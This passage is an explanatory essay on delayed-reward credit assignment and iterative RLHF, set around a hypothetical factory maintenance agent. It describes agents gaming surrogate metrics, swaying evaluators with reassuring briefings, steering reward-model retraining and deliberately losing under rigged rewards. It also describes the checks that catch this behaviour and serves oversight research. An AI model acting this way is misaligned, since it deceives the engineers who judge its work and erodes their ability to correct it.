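An extra reward at the end corrects any remaining error, so the total reward for a run stays the same, and so does the best policy, even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions make learning faster.

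For a skipped service in the factory, a perfect predictor would divide the credit as follows, in millions of dollars compared with servicing the machine:

| Moment | Predicted result | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 0 | |
| The agent skips the service | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Then nothing breaks (70 percent) | +1 | +1.5 |
| Or the machine breaks (30 percent) | −4 | −3.5 |

The skip gets −0.5 whatever happens next. The effect of luck is credited to the later moment when the outcome becomes known, where it averages to zero (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 0). A panel that judged this way would not praise the bad decision in the seven out of ten cases where nothing breaks.

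However, the predictor has to learn that the risk is 30 percent, and somebody still has to collect the cases that establish it. RUDDER's advantage is that the predictor can learn from any completed record and recognize patterns in it. In the paper's introductory example, a watch repairer wants to know whether fixing a certain brand is profitable. Delivery costs obscure the answer, but some of them depend on the weather, so a predictor can learn to attribute those costs to the weather instead of to the watch. A factory's predictor might likewise learn to account for an operator who overloads a machine every spring.

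In one experiment, which resembles a maintenance decision, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affected its score. The right pair lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at the end, while any other opening gained 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the right pair far faster than the temporal-difference and reward-shaping methods it was compared with. The advantage was smaller on 52 Atari video games, where adding RUDDER to a standard training method sped up learning on 32 games and raised final scores on 29. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their network has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can introduce misleading rewards.

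The original network is now mostly of historical interest, but the idea is still in use. One method based on it, described in Zhang's survey, trains a small network to rate an agent's progress from 0 to 1 and credits each step with the increase in that rating.

### Looking back from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, which dates from 2019, compares how probable an action was beforehand with how probable it looks once the outcome is known. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, illustrate it with someone who stays dry in an afternoon shower. That person can credit the umbrella they picked up in the morning and ignore the rest of the day. The method multiplies each later reward by

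h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

where π is the agent's policy and h is the probability that the agent had taken action a in state s, given the outcome.

If the maintenance agent skips half of all services and only skipped machines break, every breakdown follows a skip, so the ratio for skipping is 1/0.5 = 2. Breakdowns follow 15 percent of all decisions, so the method assigns skipping an expected cost of 0.15 × 2 × $5 million = $1.5 million, which is correct. Repainting the control room is equally common with and without a breakdown, so repainting and not repainting both have a ratio of 1, and the method gives neither an advantage.

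Ramesh and colleagues tested this on a 50-step version of the umbrella problem. The right first action gained 0.02 points at the end and the wrong one lost 0.02, while every earlier step added −0.08 or 0.12 at random. By the same arithmetic as for the daily agent, comparing the totals alone would take about 4,800 episodes per action. An earlier hindsight method learned slowly even with perfect hindsight, because it still credited each action with the noisy reward that came immediately after it. The researchers applied the hindsight ratio to those rewards too, which made learning much faster. They also found that ordinary methods are still preferable when informative feedback comes soon after an action.

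An agent that writes text has too many possible actions for anyone to calculate these probabilities exactly. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model to estimate them. After a run, they add the successful ending to the model's prompt and score each action the agent took by the probability the model now assigns to it. They divide this score by the run's average and limit the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. They then multiply the discounted final reward by the ratio, standardize the result and add it to GRPO's credit.

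ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text form, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on these tasks to 91.4 percent, from 77.6 percent with GRPO alone. On WebShop, where agents shop on a simulated website, success rose from 66.1 to 73.8 percent, and the average run fell from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. The hindsight scoring took 8.3 percent of the training time. But the best rival, an earlier method that compares actions taken in matching states, had already reached 90.8 percent on ALFWorld and 72.8 percent on WebShop. The improvement over it is smaller than the variation between training runs.

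A separate model can score the earlier actions instead. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, used JEV, a model that answers questions with choices or scores instead of text. When JEV chose the actions, it completed only 42.9 percent of the ALFWorld tasks. A typical mistake was putting a mug on the table before heating it. The researchers then had JEV score every action of a smaller agent after each run. When they asked whether an action had helped achieve the goal, JEV scored actions that completed a subgoal 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than actions that changed nothing. The gap was only 0.05 when they asked whether the task would succeed, because the answer to that question is the same for every action in a finished run.

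The question also determined how much the agent learned. These are the success rates, in percent, for an agent with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Source of credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| Outcome plus the agent's own hindsight scores | 87.0 | 68.5 |
| Outcome plus JEV: "Did this action help?" | 82.9 | 71.4 |
| Outcome plus JEV: "Will the task succeed?" | 69.3 | 68.3 |

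The second row comes from Tan and colleagues. The two studies had different setups, so it is unsafe to rank their methods against each other, but the comparison between JEV's two questions comes from a single study. A panel reading two years of work orders should probably also consider whether each action helped, instead of letting its opinion of the whole period affect how it judges every entry.

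### What a record can't settle

All of these episodes are very short. ALFWorld runs stop after at most 50 steps and WebShop runs after 15. Zhang surveyed 69 papers, up to the end of July 2026, and found that researchers had evaluated credit assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns. Agents that fix real software issues often need 50 to 100 turns or more. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in full, only 10 report repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how many of the published gains are partly luck.

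Even with longer experiments, it would be hard to isolate one action's contribution in a physical system. The cleanest way to measure it is to return to the exact state before the action, continue once with the action and once with an alternative, and average the difference over many repeats. Software can often do this from a saved copy of its environment, but a factory can't return a worn bearing to its condition last January. A simulator can restore the earlier state, but the result then measures the action's effect in the simulator, which may differ from its effect in the factory.

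Without such reruns, it may be impossible to tell from a record whether an action helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip. In a factory version of the example, the agent services a machine whenever it detects a rattle, which happens half the time, but never logs the rattle. No machine breaks. The rattling machines might all have failed without service, in which case servicing a randomly chosen machine raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Or the rattle might have been harmless, while servicing a quiet machine would have wrecked it, in which case servicing lowers the chance by 50 points. The log is identical in both cases, so a language model reading it in hindsight can't determine which is true.

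Random assignment avoids the problem. If someone other than the agent draws lots to decide which services to skip on low-risk machines, the skipped and serviced machines differ only by chance.

### Credit follows the score

Credit assignment finds the actions that raised the score, whether or not they were good work. In the earlier example, a factory that skipped the service won approval 76 percent of the time with candid briefings. Reassuring briefings raised that to 91 percent, while paying for the service raised it only to 85, so even a flawless method would credit the reassuring briefings with 15 percentage points and the service with 9. It would also detect the briefings' effect first, because that takes about 90 runs per group at 80 percent power, compared with about 300 for the service.

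The methods above all credit a briefing for improving the verdict, even if it misled the panel. A predictor like RUDDER's will raise its forecast of the verdict after a reassuring briefing. Hindsight credit also rewards reassurance. If the agent reassures the panel after half of all breakdowns, reassurance will appear in 78 percent of the approved cases, which raises its credit by a factor of about 1.6. Crude credit is safer in this respect because it gives the agent less chance to learn which briefings worked.

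Liu and colleagues ask whether an action helped achieve the goal, which partly solves the problem. If the supervisor defines the goal as keeping the machines running at low cost, a careful judge would give the reassuring briefing no credit. But their training method adds the judge's scores to an outcome reward that still favours reassurance, and the agent's own text can sway the judge.

The supervisor could also score the same actions twice, once by dividing up the panel's verdict and once by dividing up the factory's costs, taken from records the agent can't alter. The service earns credit on both. The reassuring briefing earns 15 points on the verdict and nothing on the costs, which is a good reason to read it closely. A clear, honest explanation of a sound decision could show the same pattern, so the comparison only identifies which actions to examine.

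### Provisional rewards

Training can continue while the verdict is pending, because a developer can give the provisional rewards mentioned earlier and revise them as evidence comes in. If an engineer first values January's skipped service at +$0.5 million and revises this to −$0.5 million after an inspection in June, training has to apply a correction of −$1 million, because the original reward has already changed the policy. The correction is only approximate, since by June the agent may respond to the same situation quite differently than it did in January.

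*Impatient Bandits* (2025) makes this kind of revision systematic for a program that repeatedly chooses among options with delayed rewards. The algorithm estimates each option's intermediate results as well as its final reward, so partial results can improve the forecast before the full outcome is known.

If the developer revises rewards only after complaints, an action whose harm stays hidden keeps its overly high first reward, and the agent learns to prefer such actions. Revising a random sample of rewards on fixed dates would reduce this bias.

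### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

Economists face a similar delay when they want to know whether a job training programme still raises employment nine years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements, called surrogates, into a forecast of the long-term outcome:

μ(s, x) = E[ Y | S = s, X = x ]

Y is the long-term outcome, S the set of surrogates, and X what was known about each person beforehand. The researchers estimate μ from older data that include both S and Y, then calculate it for everyone in a new trial. The estimated long-term effect is the average difference in μ between people with and without the programme.

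They tested this on a programme in California by hiding the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and using three other sites as the older data. Employment, earnings and benefits in the first six quarters were enough to produce an estimate close to the real nine-year effect, with a standard error 35 percent smaller.

In a maintenance example, the precision comes from checking each machine for vibration a month after a skipped service. By then, half of the machines that will break have vibrated noticeably, as have 10 percent of those that will survive. By Bayes' rule, a vibrating machine has a 68 percent risk of breaking, so the expected value of the skip is −2.4 million dollars. For a quiet machine, the risk is 19 percent and the expected value is +0.04 million. The average over all skips is still −0.5 million, but the standard deviation falls from 2.3 million to 1.0 million. The supervisor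 now needs about 17 skips instead of 84 to put the average two standard errors below zero, and can judge each of them after a month.

The method rests on three conditions. Whether someone got the programme must be as good as random once X is known. The surrogates must also carry its whole effect, a condition called surrogacy:

W ⊥ Y | S, X

In words, once S and X are known, the treatment W adds no information about Y. Finally, S must predict Y in the new trial just as it did in the older data. The supervisor can't use the available data to check these conditions jointly, because nobody in the new trial has a known long-term outcome yet.

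A hidden influence on both the surrogates and the outcome can break surrogacy even when nobody is cheating. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could raise users' short-term engagement but reduce the number who stay, which is known as the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a variant of the method for cases with such hidden influences.

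An agent can break surrogacy much more directly by improving only the surrogate. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements, which predict purchases as long as the advertisements are informative. Clickbait gets clicks without creating any interest in the product. In the factory, the agent could schedule greasing just before every vibration reading. If no machine then vibrates noticeably, every skip scores +0.04 million dollars on the index, while the true average remains −0.5 million. The older data would not reveal the problem, because nobody had a reason to time greasing this way before an agent was rewarded for its score on the index.

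Using several surrogates makes this harder, especially if different people measure them. The supervisor could add oil samples and temperature readings to the vibration data. The long-term outcome should also be breakdowns and costs rather than the panel's verdict, because the best predictor of the verdict might be the panel's mood after each briefing, which the agent can influence.

Once the real outcomes arrive, the supervisor can compare them with the index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with 18 months of revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that maximized revenue over only the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. For the factory, the supervisor should make the comparison on randomly chosen machines and repeat it for each new agent, because each agent may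 find a different way to improve the readings.

### Recursive forecasting

Another way to avoid a long wait is to break one distant forecast into several short ones. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in April 2026, considers a model that can forecast well but cares only about rewards it receives soon after answering. If someone asks it in August about an election in November, its trainers can't yet check the answer. They can reward it only for looking convincing, so the model has no reason to be accurate. The proposal replaces the single forecast with a chain:

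- On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September about its October forecast.
- On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast. The trainers compare this with the August answer and reward the August answer for accuracy.
- On 7 October, it forecasts the election itself, and the trainers use this forecast to reward the September answer.
- On 7 November, the result is known, and the trainers use it to reward the October answer.

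Only the last forecast is scored against the real result, but in theory that is enough to make the earlier forecasts honest too. In October the model does best by forecasting the real result. It therefore does best in September by predicting an honest October forecast, and the same reasoning extends back to August. Each forecast is rewarded within about a month.

This is nearly temporal-difference learning. V(s) is the August forecast, V(s′) is the September forecast, there is no reward in between, and the discount factor is 1, so the error is V(s′) − V(s). But Arun's main purpose is to get honest answers from a model that can already forecast, and Arun hopes the incentive works even before the model is trained on it. Arun reports no experiment testing the proposal.

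Its most important condition is that the developers keep control of the final reward. If they lose it, the model can give any answer as long as its later answers agree. The measurement behind the reward also has to be sound, so controlling the reward software isn't enough. If the last link in the factory's chain is the panel's verdict, the model will forecast the opinion of a panel that has had two years of briefings. If the last link is the failure log, the model will forecast what the log records, including any breakdown the agent has blamed on an operator. The chain should therefore end with an engineer inspecting the machine.

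The forecast also shouldn't affect the outcome much, or the model may learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them. Arun imagines AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up and the forecast comes true. The problem is harder if the forecasting model also acts between forecasts, so the maintenance agent is a poor choice of forecaster for its own machines.

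The plan also works only if the model expects its trainers to carry it out. If it expects them to grade it on appearances instead, it will go back to trying to sound convincing.

Nobody should train another agent to score well on the forecasts, because that agent could learn to tamper with the final measurement in the chain. This may be the most awkward condition for a supervisor. Like the yearly check discussed earlier, the forecasts are safer for deciding whether to keep an agent in service than for training one.

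Small biases can also add up along the chain. Assume the model is rewarded for coming close to the next forecast q but also slightly prefers low numbers, so that it chooses its answer p to maximize −(p − q)² − bp. The best answer is p = q − b/2. If b/2 is 2 percentage points and the true breakdown risk is 30 percent, four successive links produce these forecasts, from the last to the first:

30 → 28 → 26 → 24 → 22

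The first forecast is 8 points too low, and the apparent loss from skipping a service shrinks from $500,000 to $100,000. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the bias can grow exponentially instead. An error that enters only once, such as one caused by a gap in the model's knowledge of bearings, stays at 2 points however long the chain is.

Training can correct the repeated bias, because each forecast differs from the next in the same direction. The final forecast is the hardest to correct, because it is compared with whether the machine actually breaks, which is a yes-or-no outcome. At a risk of 30 percent, the trainers would need about 2,100 machines before a 2-percentage-point error exceeded two standard errors.

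### What a verdict can teach after the model has gone

By the time the panel gives its verdict, the developer has probably replaced the model that did the work. Rewarding the old model would achieve nothing, so the verdict's value depends on how much of it applies to the successor.

Facts about the machines carry over best. If randomly chosen skips led to a breakdown 30 percent of the time, that risk mostly reflects the condition of the bearings, whichever model was in charge. The records can also train a predictor like RUDDER's, which learns from completed runs. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest giving it the runs of human experts, and argue that it can credit an expert's key actions even when the run went badly. A retired agent's good decisions in a bad year could be useful in the same way.

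Hindsight ratios carry over less well to a successor model because they depend on how often a particular policy takes each action. Ramesh and colleagues explain that researchers usually train hindsight models only on the latest data for this reason. Developers can reweight an old run by how likely the successor is to act the same way, but the weights for each action are multiplied together. If the successor is 10 percent less likely to take each recorded action, a run of 12 monthly actions has a weight of 0.9¹² = 0.28, while a run of 365 daily actions has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, too small to be useful. Reweighting one decision at a time avoids these tiny weights but requires an estimate of what the successor would have done next.

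Old situations also make good tests. The supervisor can give the successor the readings its predecessor had in January and see whether it skips the service. The test takes minutes, and two years of evidence about the machines helps the supervisor determine the right answer. That answer should still depend on what the agent could have known in January, so a skip that was reasonable then remains reasonable even if the machine later broke. These cases have to stay out of the successor's training data, or it could pass by remembering the answers.

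The briefings need the most care, because a model could easily learn how to win over a panel from two years of briefings paired with the panel's reactions. If the developer trains the successor on the whole archive, it may learn its predecessor's ways of influencing the panel along with what it knew about bearings, and an AI evaluator updated from the same verdicts could learn to reward that influence. It would be safer to train the successor on the work orders and inspection results, and leave out the briefings until engineers who never dealt with the old agent have read them.

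## Retraining the evaluator on the agent's own work

A frozen reward model can't learn from new verdicts, and an agent that trains against it for long enough may find its mistakes. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, using a frozen reward model that compared each solution with a reference answer. After about 120 training steps, the rewards jumped towards the maximum of 1.0 while accuracy on test problems fell. The language model's average score on five tests dropped from 54.9 percent before training to 38.9 percent after.

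The usual response is to keep retraining the reward model, which engineers call iterative RLHF:

1. The agent produces new work.
2. People, or a model standing in for them, judge a sample of it.
3. The developer retrains the reward model on those judgments.
4. The developer trains the agent against the new reward model and starts again.

Suppose a reward model scores the factory's work orders, and the developer updates it every month using the engineers' ratings of that month's orders. The agent writes the orders, so its choices determine which cases the reward model learns from.

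### Hidden incentives to change the data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can learn to predict better, or it can drive away users who are hard to predict. An incentive to drive them away exists if doing so would improve the score, and it is hidden if the training method wouldn't teach the system to do so, even with unlimited training.

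In one of their tests, a system had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The intended solution was to guess zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training ignored this future benefit. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. This loop compared results over many steps, so it could favour copies that had made their own task easier. Some systems then learned to guess above 0.5, although the researchers had not changed how they scored predictions.

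If a developer trains ten maintenance agents myopically and keeps the two with the best ratings at the end of the year, the selection adds an outer loop to the training. That loop can favour agents whose early briefings happened to win over the panel.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it didn't benefit from its own earlier changes. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

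### The agent leads and the reward model follows

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses the retraining loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The agent's policy is the leader, and the follower is the reward model, which is trained on judgments of the agent's outputs.

Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and r_φ(x, y) the score for output y in response to request x. The policy maximizes

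J(θ, φ) = E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. Retraining gives the reward model new parameters φ*(θ), which depend on the policy because the policy produced the training data. With F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), the chain rule splits the effect of a small change in the policy into two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

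The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, which standard training leaves out, is the parameter-steering gradient. It measures how the agent's new outputs change the next reward model and how that change affects the agent's score.

Gauthier and colleagues show that an agent trained on both parts would in effect be maximizing

r_φ*(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

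I(x, y) is the direction in which extra training on y would move the reward model's parameters, and ḡ is the direction that would raise the agent's average score fastest. Their product is positive if the two point in roughly the same direction. An output therefore gets a bonus on top of its score if training on it would raise the average score the next reward model gives the agent, and a penalty if it would lower that average.

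In a simple case, accurate labels prevent an agent that anticipates retraining from manipulating the reward model. Suppose the reward model minimizes its squared error on the agent's current outputs and can add any constant to its scores. At the best fit, its errors average zero, so the average score equals the average label. Apart from the KL penalty, a policy that takes full account of retraining therefore maximizes the average label, which is the outputs' average true worth if the labels are accurate.

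### Alignment collapse

Training that ignores the steering part can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. Each score is the output's true worth plus an error, and the ordinary gradient doesn't separate the two, so the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. People then judge those outputs, and retraining on their judgments corrects the error. But by then the policy has moved on to other outputs that the reward model has little training data on, and the cycle repeats.

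The problem is easiest to see with a linear reward model, which can learn that more of something is better but not that there can be too much of it. A factory gains from fewer maintenance interruptions up to a point, but a linear model that has learned to reward fewer interruptions will keep doing so after the machines start to deteriorate. In an idealized version of the game, Gauthier and colleagues prove that the agent settles beyond the best point, even though the labels are correct.

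### Foresighted policy optimization

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds the missing term back to the score with a weight γ. It has three forms, shown here for a reward model trained on squared error:

| Form | Added to the score | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | γ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩ | The inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every trained parameter of the reward model, and true labels |
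| Relaxed | −γ(r − U)‖∇r‖² | The true worth U of each output |
| Lookahead | γ(rₜ − rₜ₋₁) | The current and previous versions of the reward model |

The exact form is impractical for large models. The relaxed form accounts only for how training on an output would change that output's own score. The squared gradient norm, ‖∇r‖², measures how easily a training step moves the score.

Suppose output A scores 7 but is worth 5, while output B scores 6.5 and is worth 6.5. With a squared gradient norm of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the relaxed form gives

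A: 7 − 0.5 × (7 − 5) × 1 = 6

B: 6.5 − 0.5 × (6.5 − 6.5) × 1 = 6.5

Standard training would reinforce A, but the corrected score favours B.

The lookahead form doesn't require the developer to know that A is worth 5. One training step on A's label, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers A's score by about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, to 6.8. This drop suggests that the old score was too high. To make up for the small step, the developer weights the drop by 0.5/0.1 = 5. A then falls to 6.8 − 5 × 0.2 = 5.8, and B wins again. In practice, the correction is rougher because the developer estimates it for new outputs using a reward model trained on other outputs.

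### Experiments on collapse

In one simulation, the agent chose a point in a ten-dimensional space where true worth peaked at one location. Standard training first moved the agent towards the peak and then away from it, while the relaxed correction brought it almost exactly there. Collapse depended heavily on the reward model. A network with two layers of 32 units did badly, but increasing each layer to 256 units largely eliminated collapse without any correction. Storing 500 recent examples instead of one didn't reliably help the small network, but keeping every example did. Collapse is therefore most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people value, or when its training drops old judgments.

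The language-model experiment used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. For each of 500 prompts, the agent wrote eight short answers, and the developer's program trained it to imitate the one with the highest score. The resulting models then answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A 9-billion-parameter model compared their answers, which were not labeled by source.

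| Compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The relaxed version's lead is hard to interpret because, unlike standard training, it consulted the source of the labels each time it picked an answer. Some of the gain may come from that extra information instead of from foresight. Its model also declined to answer some easy questions. For example, it responded that it had no information about a Gulf state called the United something, which the standard model correctly named.

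The lookahead comparison is fairer, but the evidence is weak. The published p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run.

The labels are the weakest part of the experiment. A frozen copy of the same small Llama model rated answers by the probability it assigned to their wording, so "true worth" roughly meant how predictable the text was. Gauthier and colleagues also compared the trained models only with each other, so the win rates don't show that standard training made the original model worse.

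The theory assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, but that assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked in their simulation. The relaxed correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the version with the inverse matrix.

### How far ordinary retraining gets

Retraining can work reasonably well without a correction. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the loop, with a fixed 7-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The gap between the reward model's scores and the fixed model's shrank each round but didn't disappear, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. The best results came from training each new reward model on the judgments from all rounds so far and restarting the agent from its original version each time. Agents that continued from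 a badly over-optimized version often failed to recover.

Hong and colleagues also got better results by updating their reward model throughout training. The language model's average rose to 58.0 percent instead of collapsing. A simple program that checked answers did almost as well by itself, at 57.5 percent. The program also supplied the correct examples for the updates, and 96 percent of the solutions it accepted in a preliminary test were correct.

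In both studies, the agent had no way to influence the source of the labels. The factory's engineers are easier to influence, which complicates the advice to keep all past judgments. The archive will contain the engineers' early ratings, but also those they gave after a year of reassuring briefings. The supervisor should store the date of each rating and the rater's contact with the agent so that the developer can leave out suspect ratings later.

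Some methods skip the reward model and train the agent directly on comparisons between its outputs. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that these loops can also become unstable. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60 percent of the time, and the model starts out giving both equally often. In the main method the paper analyses, one round multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.1β), where β sets the strength of the update. If β is 10 and each round starts from the previous round's model, the odds reach 148 to 1 after five rounds, so the model almost always gives A even though people prefer it only mildly. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the model can keep cycling among them. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee stability, with gentler updates and less reliance on the model's own outputs.

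### Evaluators that rewrite their criteria

In 2026, several groups extended retraining to the written criteria in rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that fixed rubrics invite reward hacking as the agent improves, and that competition between an agent and its evaluator can provide a useful training signal even without outside supervision. Relying on that signal alone should worry a supervisor, because no outside check would show whether the agent and evaluator had both drifted.

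Other designs keep part of the evaluation fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the rubric writer with a frozen judge. In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model writes both the answers and the new criteria, but a separate set of base criteria never changes. *ARCO* (2026) trains its evaluator to give step scores that add up to the observed outcome. It also penalizes rubrics that stray far from their original language, because the evaluator could otherwise improve its fit by writing meaningless text.

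*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the safeguards. Its system improves a language model's harness without changing the model. In each round, the system derives new criteria from failed runs, and a judge applies them without seeing whether a run succeeded. The definition of success stays the same, and the system keeps a change to the harness only if it raises the score on separate tasks by more than a set margin. With one model, the system averaged 53.7 percent on tasks it had never seen, compared with 49.2 percent for the best rival method. A factory could similarly let an AI evaluator propose new criteria while still basing the verdict on the panel's sealed rubric.

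Freezing a poor evaluator doesn't fix it, though. *RLVP* (2026) tested a model that judged its own rule violations during training. The judge caught every violation, but it also wrongly flagged about 6 percent of the acceptable cases, which made it useless as a reward on tasks where all the attempts failed. A frozen copy was no better, so the problem didn't come from the judge changing during training.

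### Whether the agent should take account of its influence

Myopic training tries to ensure that an agent gains nothing by changing its evaluator. Foresighted policy optimization includes the agent's effect on the evaluator in its training. Despite their apparent conflict, the two approaches are compatible if the agent can change the reward model only by exposing its errors to people who will label them correctly. In that case, accounting for retraining means expecting those errors to be corrected.

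*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains when this condition holds. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and being a banker earns 10 points while being a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, so the learning process is riggable. If the parents always agree, asking either one just reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. An agent that can send its work orders to the more lenient of two engineers can rig the process in the same way. The process is much closer to uninfluenceable if someone else picks the orders and measures the bearings.

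Checking that average standards haven't moved isn't enough. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black and which side's victory it will be rewarded for. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is still one half, but the agent now loses on purpose, which is easier than winning.

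### When the labellers have been influenced

Suppose the agent's briefings have persuaded the engineers that output A, really worth 5, is worth 8. The relaxed correction treats their label as the truth:

A: 7 − 0.5 × (7 − 8) × 1 = 7.5

A now beats B by a full point, compared with half a point under standard training. A would still win if the engineers were less badly misled, as long as they labeled it above 6. The lookahead form has the same fault, because retraining on the inflated label raises A's score and the correction adds a bonus for the rise.

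As the earlier argument about averages showed, a fully foresighted agent maximizes the average label, so it has a reason to persuade the engineers if that would raise their labels. Foresighted policy optimization protects against a reward model that mispredicts people's judgments of the work, but not against errors in the judgments themselves.

Accurate labels can also mislead if the agent chooses which work people see, just as its choice of machines could bias a simulator. Someone else should therefore choose the sample at random, and unexposed engineers should label it using only measurements. The developer could then combine the two approaches, using myopic training so that no briefing earns credit for later ratings, and a lookahead correction to account for errors in the reward model. None of these experiments tested that combination.

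### Checking each new version

Late verdicts are especially useful as a fixed reference set for testing the reward model, never for training it. For example, the supervisor could collect 200 work orders that are at least two years old, either from before the agent arrived or from factories it doesn't serve. The supervisor should base the right answer for each order on the breakdown rate among many similar machines. Every version of the reward model then scores the same 200 orders.

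Suppose the old evaluator judges 180 orders correctly and the retrained one judges 170 correctly. Of the judgments that changed, 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the two evaluators were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. The supervisor should examine those 14 orders before using the retrained evaluator to train the agent.

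Hong and colleagues ran a similar check and found that their retrained reward model stayed close to 89.7 percent accuracy on a fixed benchmark throughout training. But their frozen reward model would also have scored steadily on any fixed test, even while the language model was learning to fool it. The supervisor therefore also needs independent judgments of the agent's latest work, especially its highest-scoring outputs. Wolf and colleagues compared whole distributions of scores because averages can hide disagreement among the high scores that training optimizes for.

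| Check | Warning sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Every version scores the reference set | Accuracy falls | The reward model has lost earlier lessons or learned from bad labels |
| Unexposed engineers rate a random sample of new work | The agent's scores rise but the engineers' ratings don't | The agent is exploiting errors that the reference set doesn't cover |
| The old and new versions score last month's work | The old version's favourites drop sharply | The agent was exploiting the old version |
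| Both versions score candid and reassuring reports of the same work | Only the reassuring reports gain | The new labels reflect the agent's influence |
| The regular panel rates old work orders again | Its ratings have moved by more than they varied before the agent started | The panel's own standards or beliefs have changed |

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that a developer could also monitor the steering gradient for signs of collapse, though they haven't tested this. Standard training ignores that gradient, so some of it remains when training settles down.

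If a check fails, the developer can go back to the last reward model that passed, remove the suspect labels and retrain. The developer should also restore an earlier version of the agent, since Wolf and colleagues found over-optimized agents hard to repair. This is possible only if the developer has kept earlier versions of both.

The reference set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the developer tries twenty reward models a month and keeps the one with the best reference score, this selection will gradually favour models that happen to suit those 200 orders. This is another outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. The supervisor can slow this drift by reporting only whether a version passed, and by holding back a second set of orders for an occasional check.
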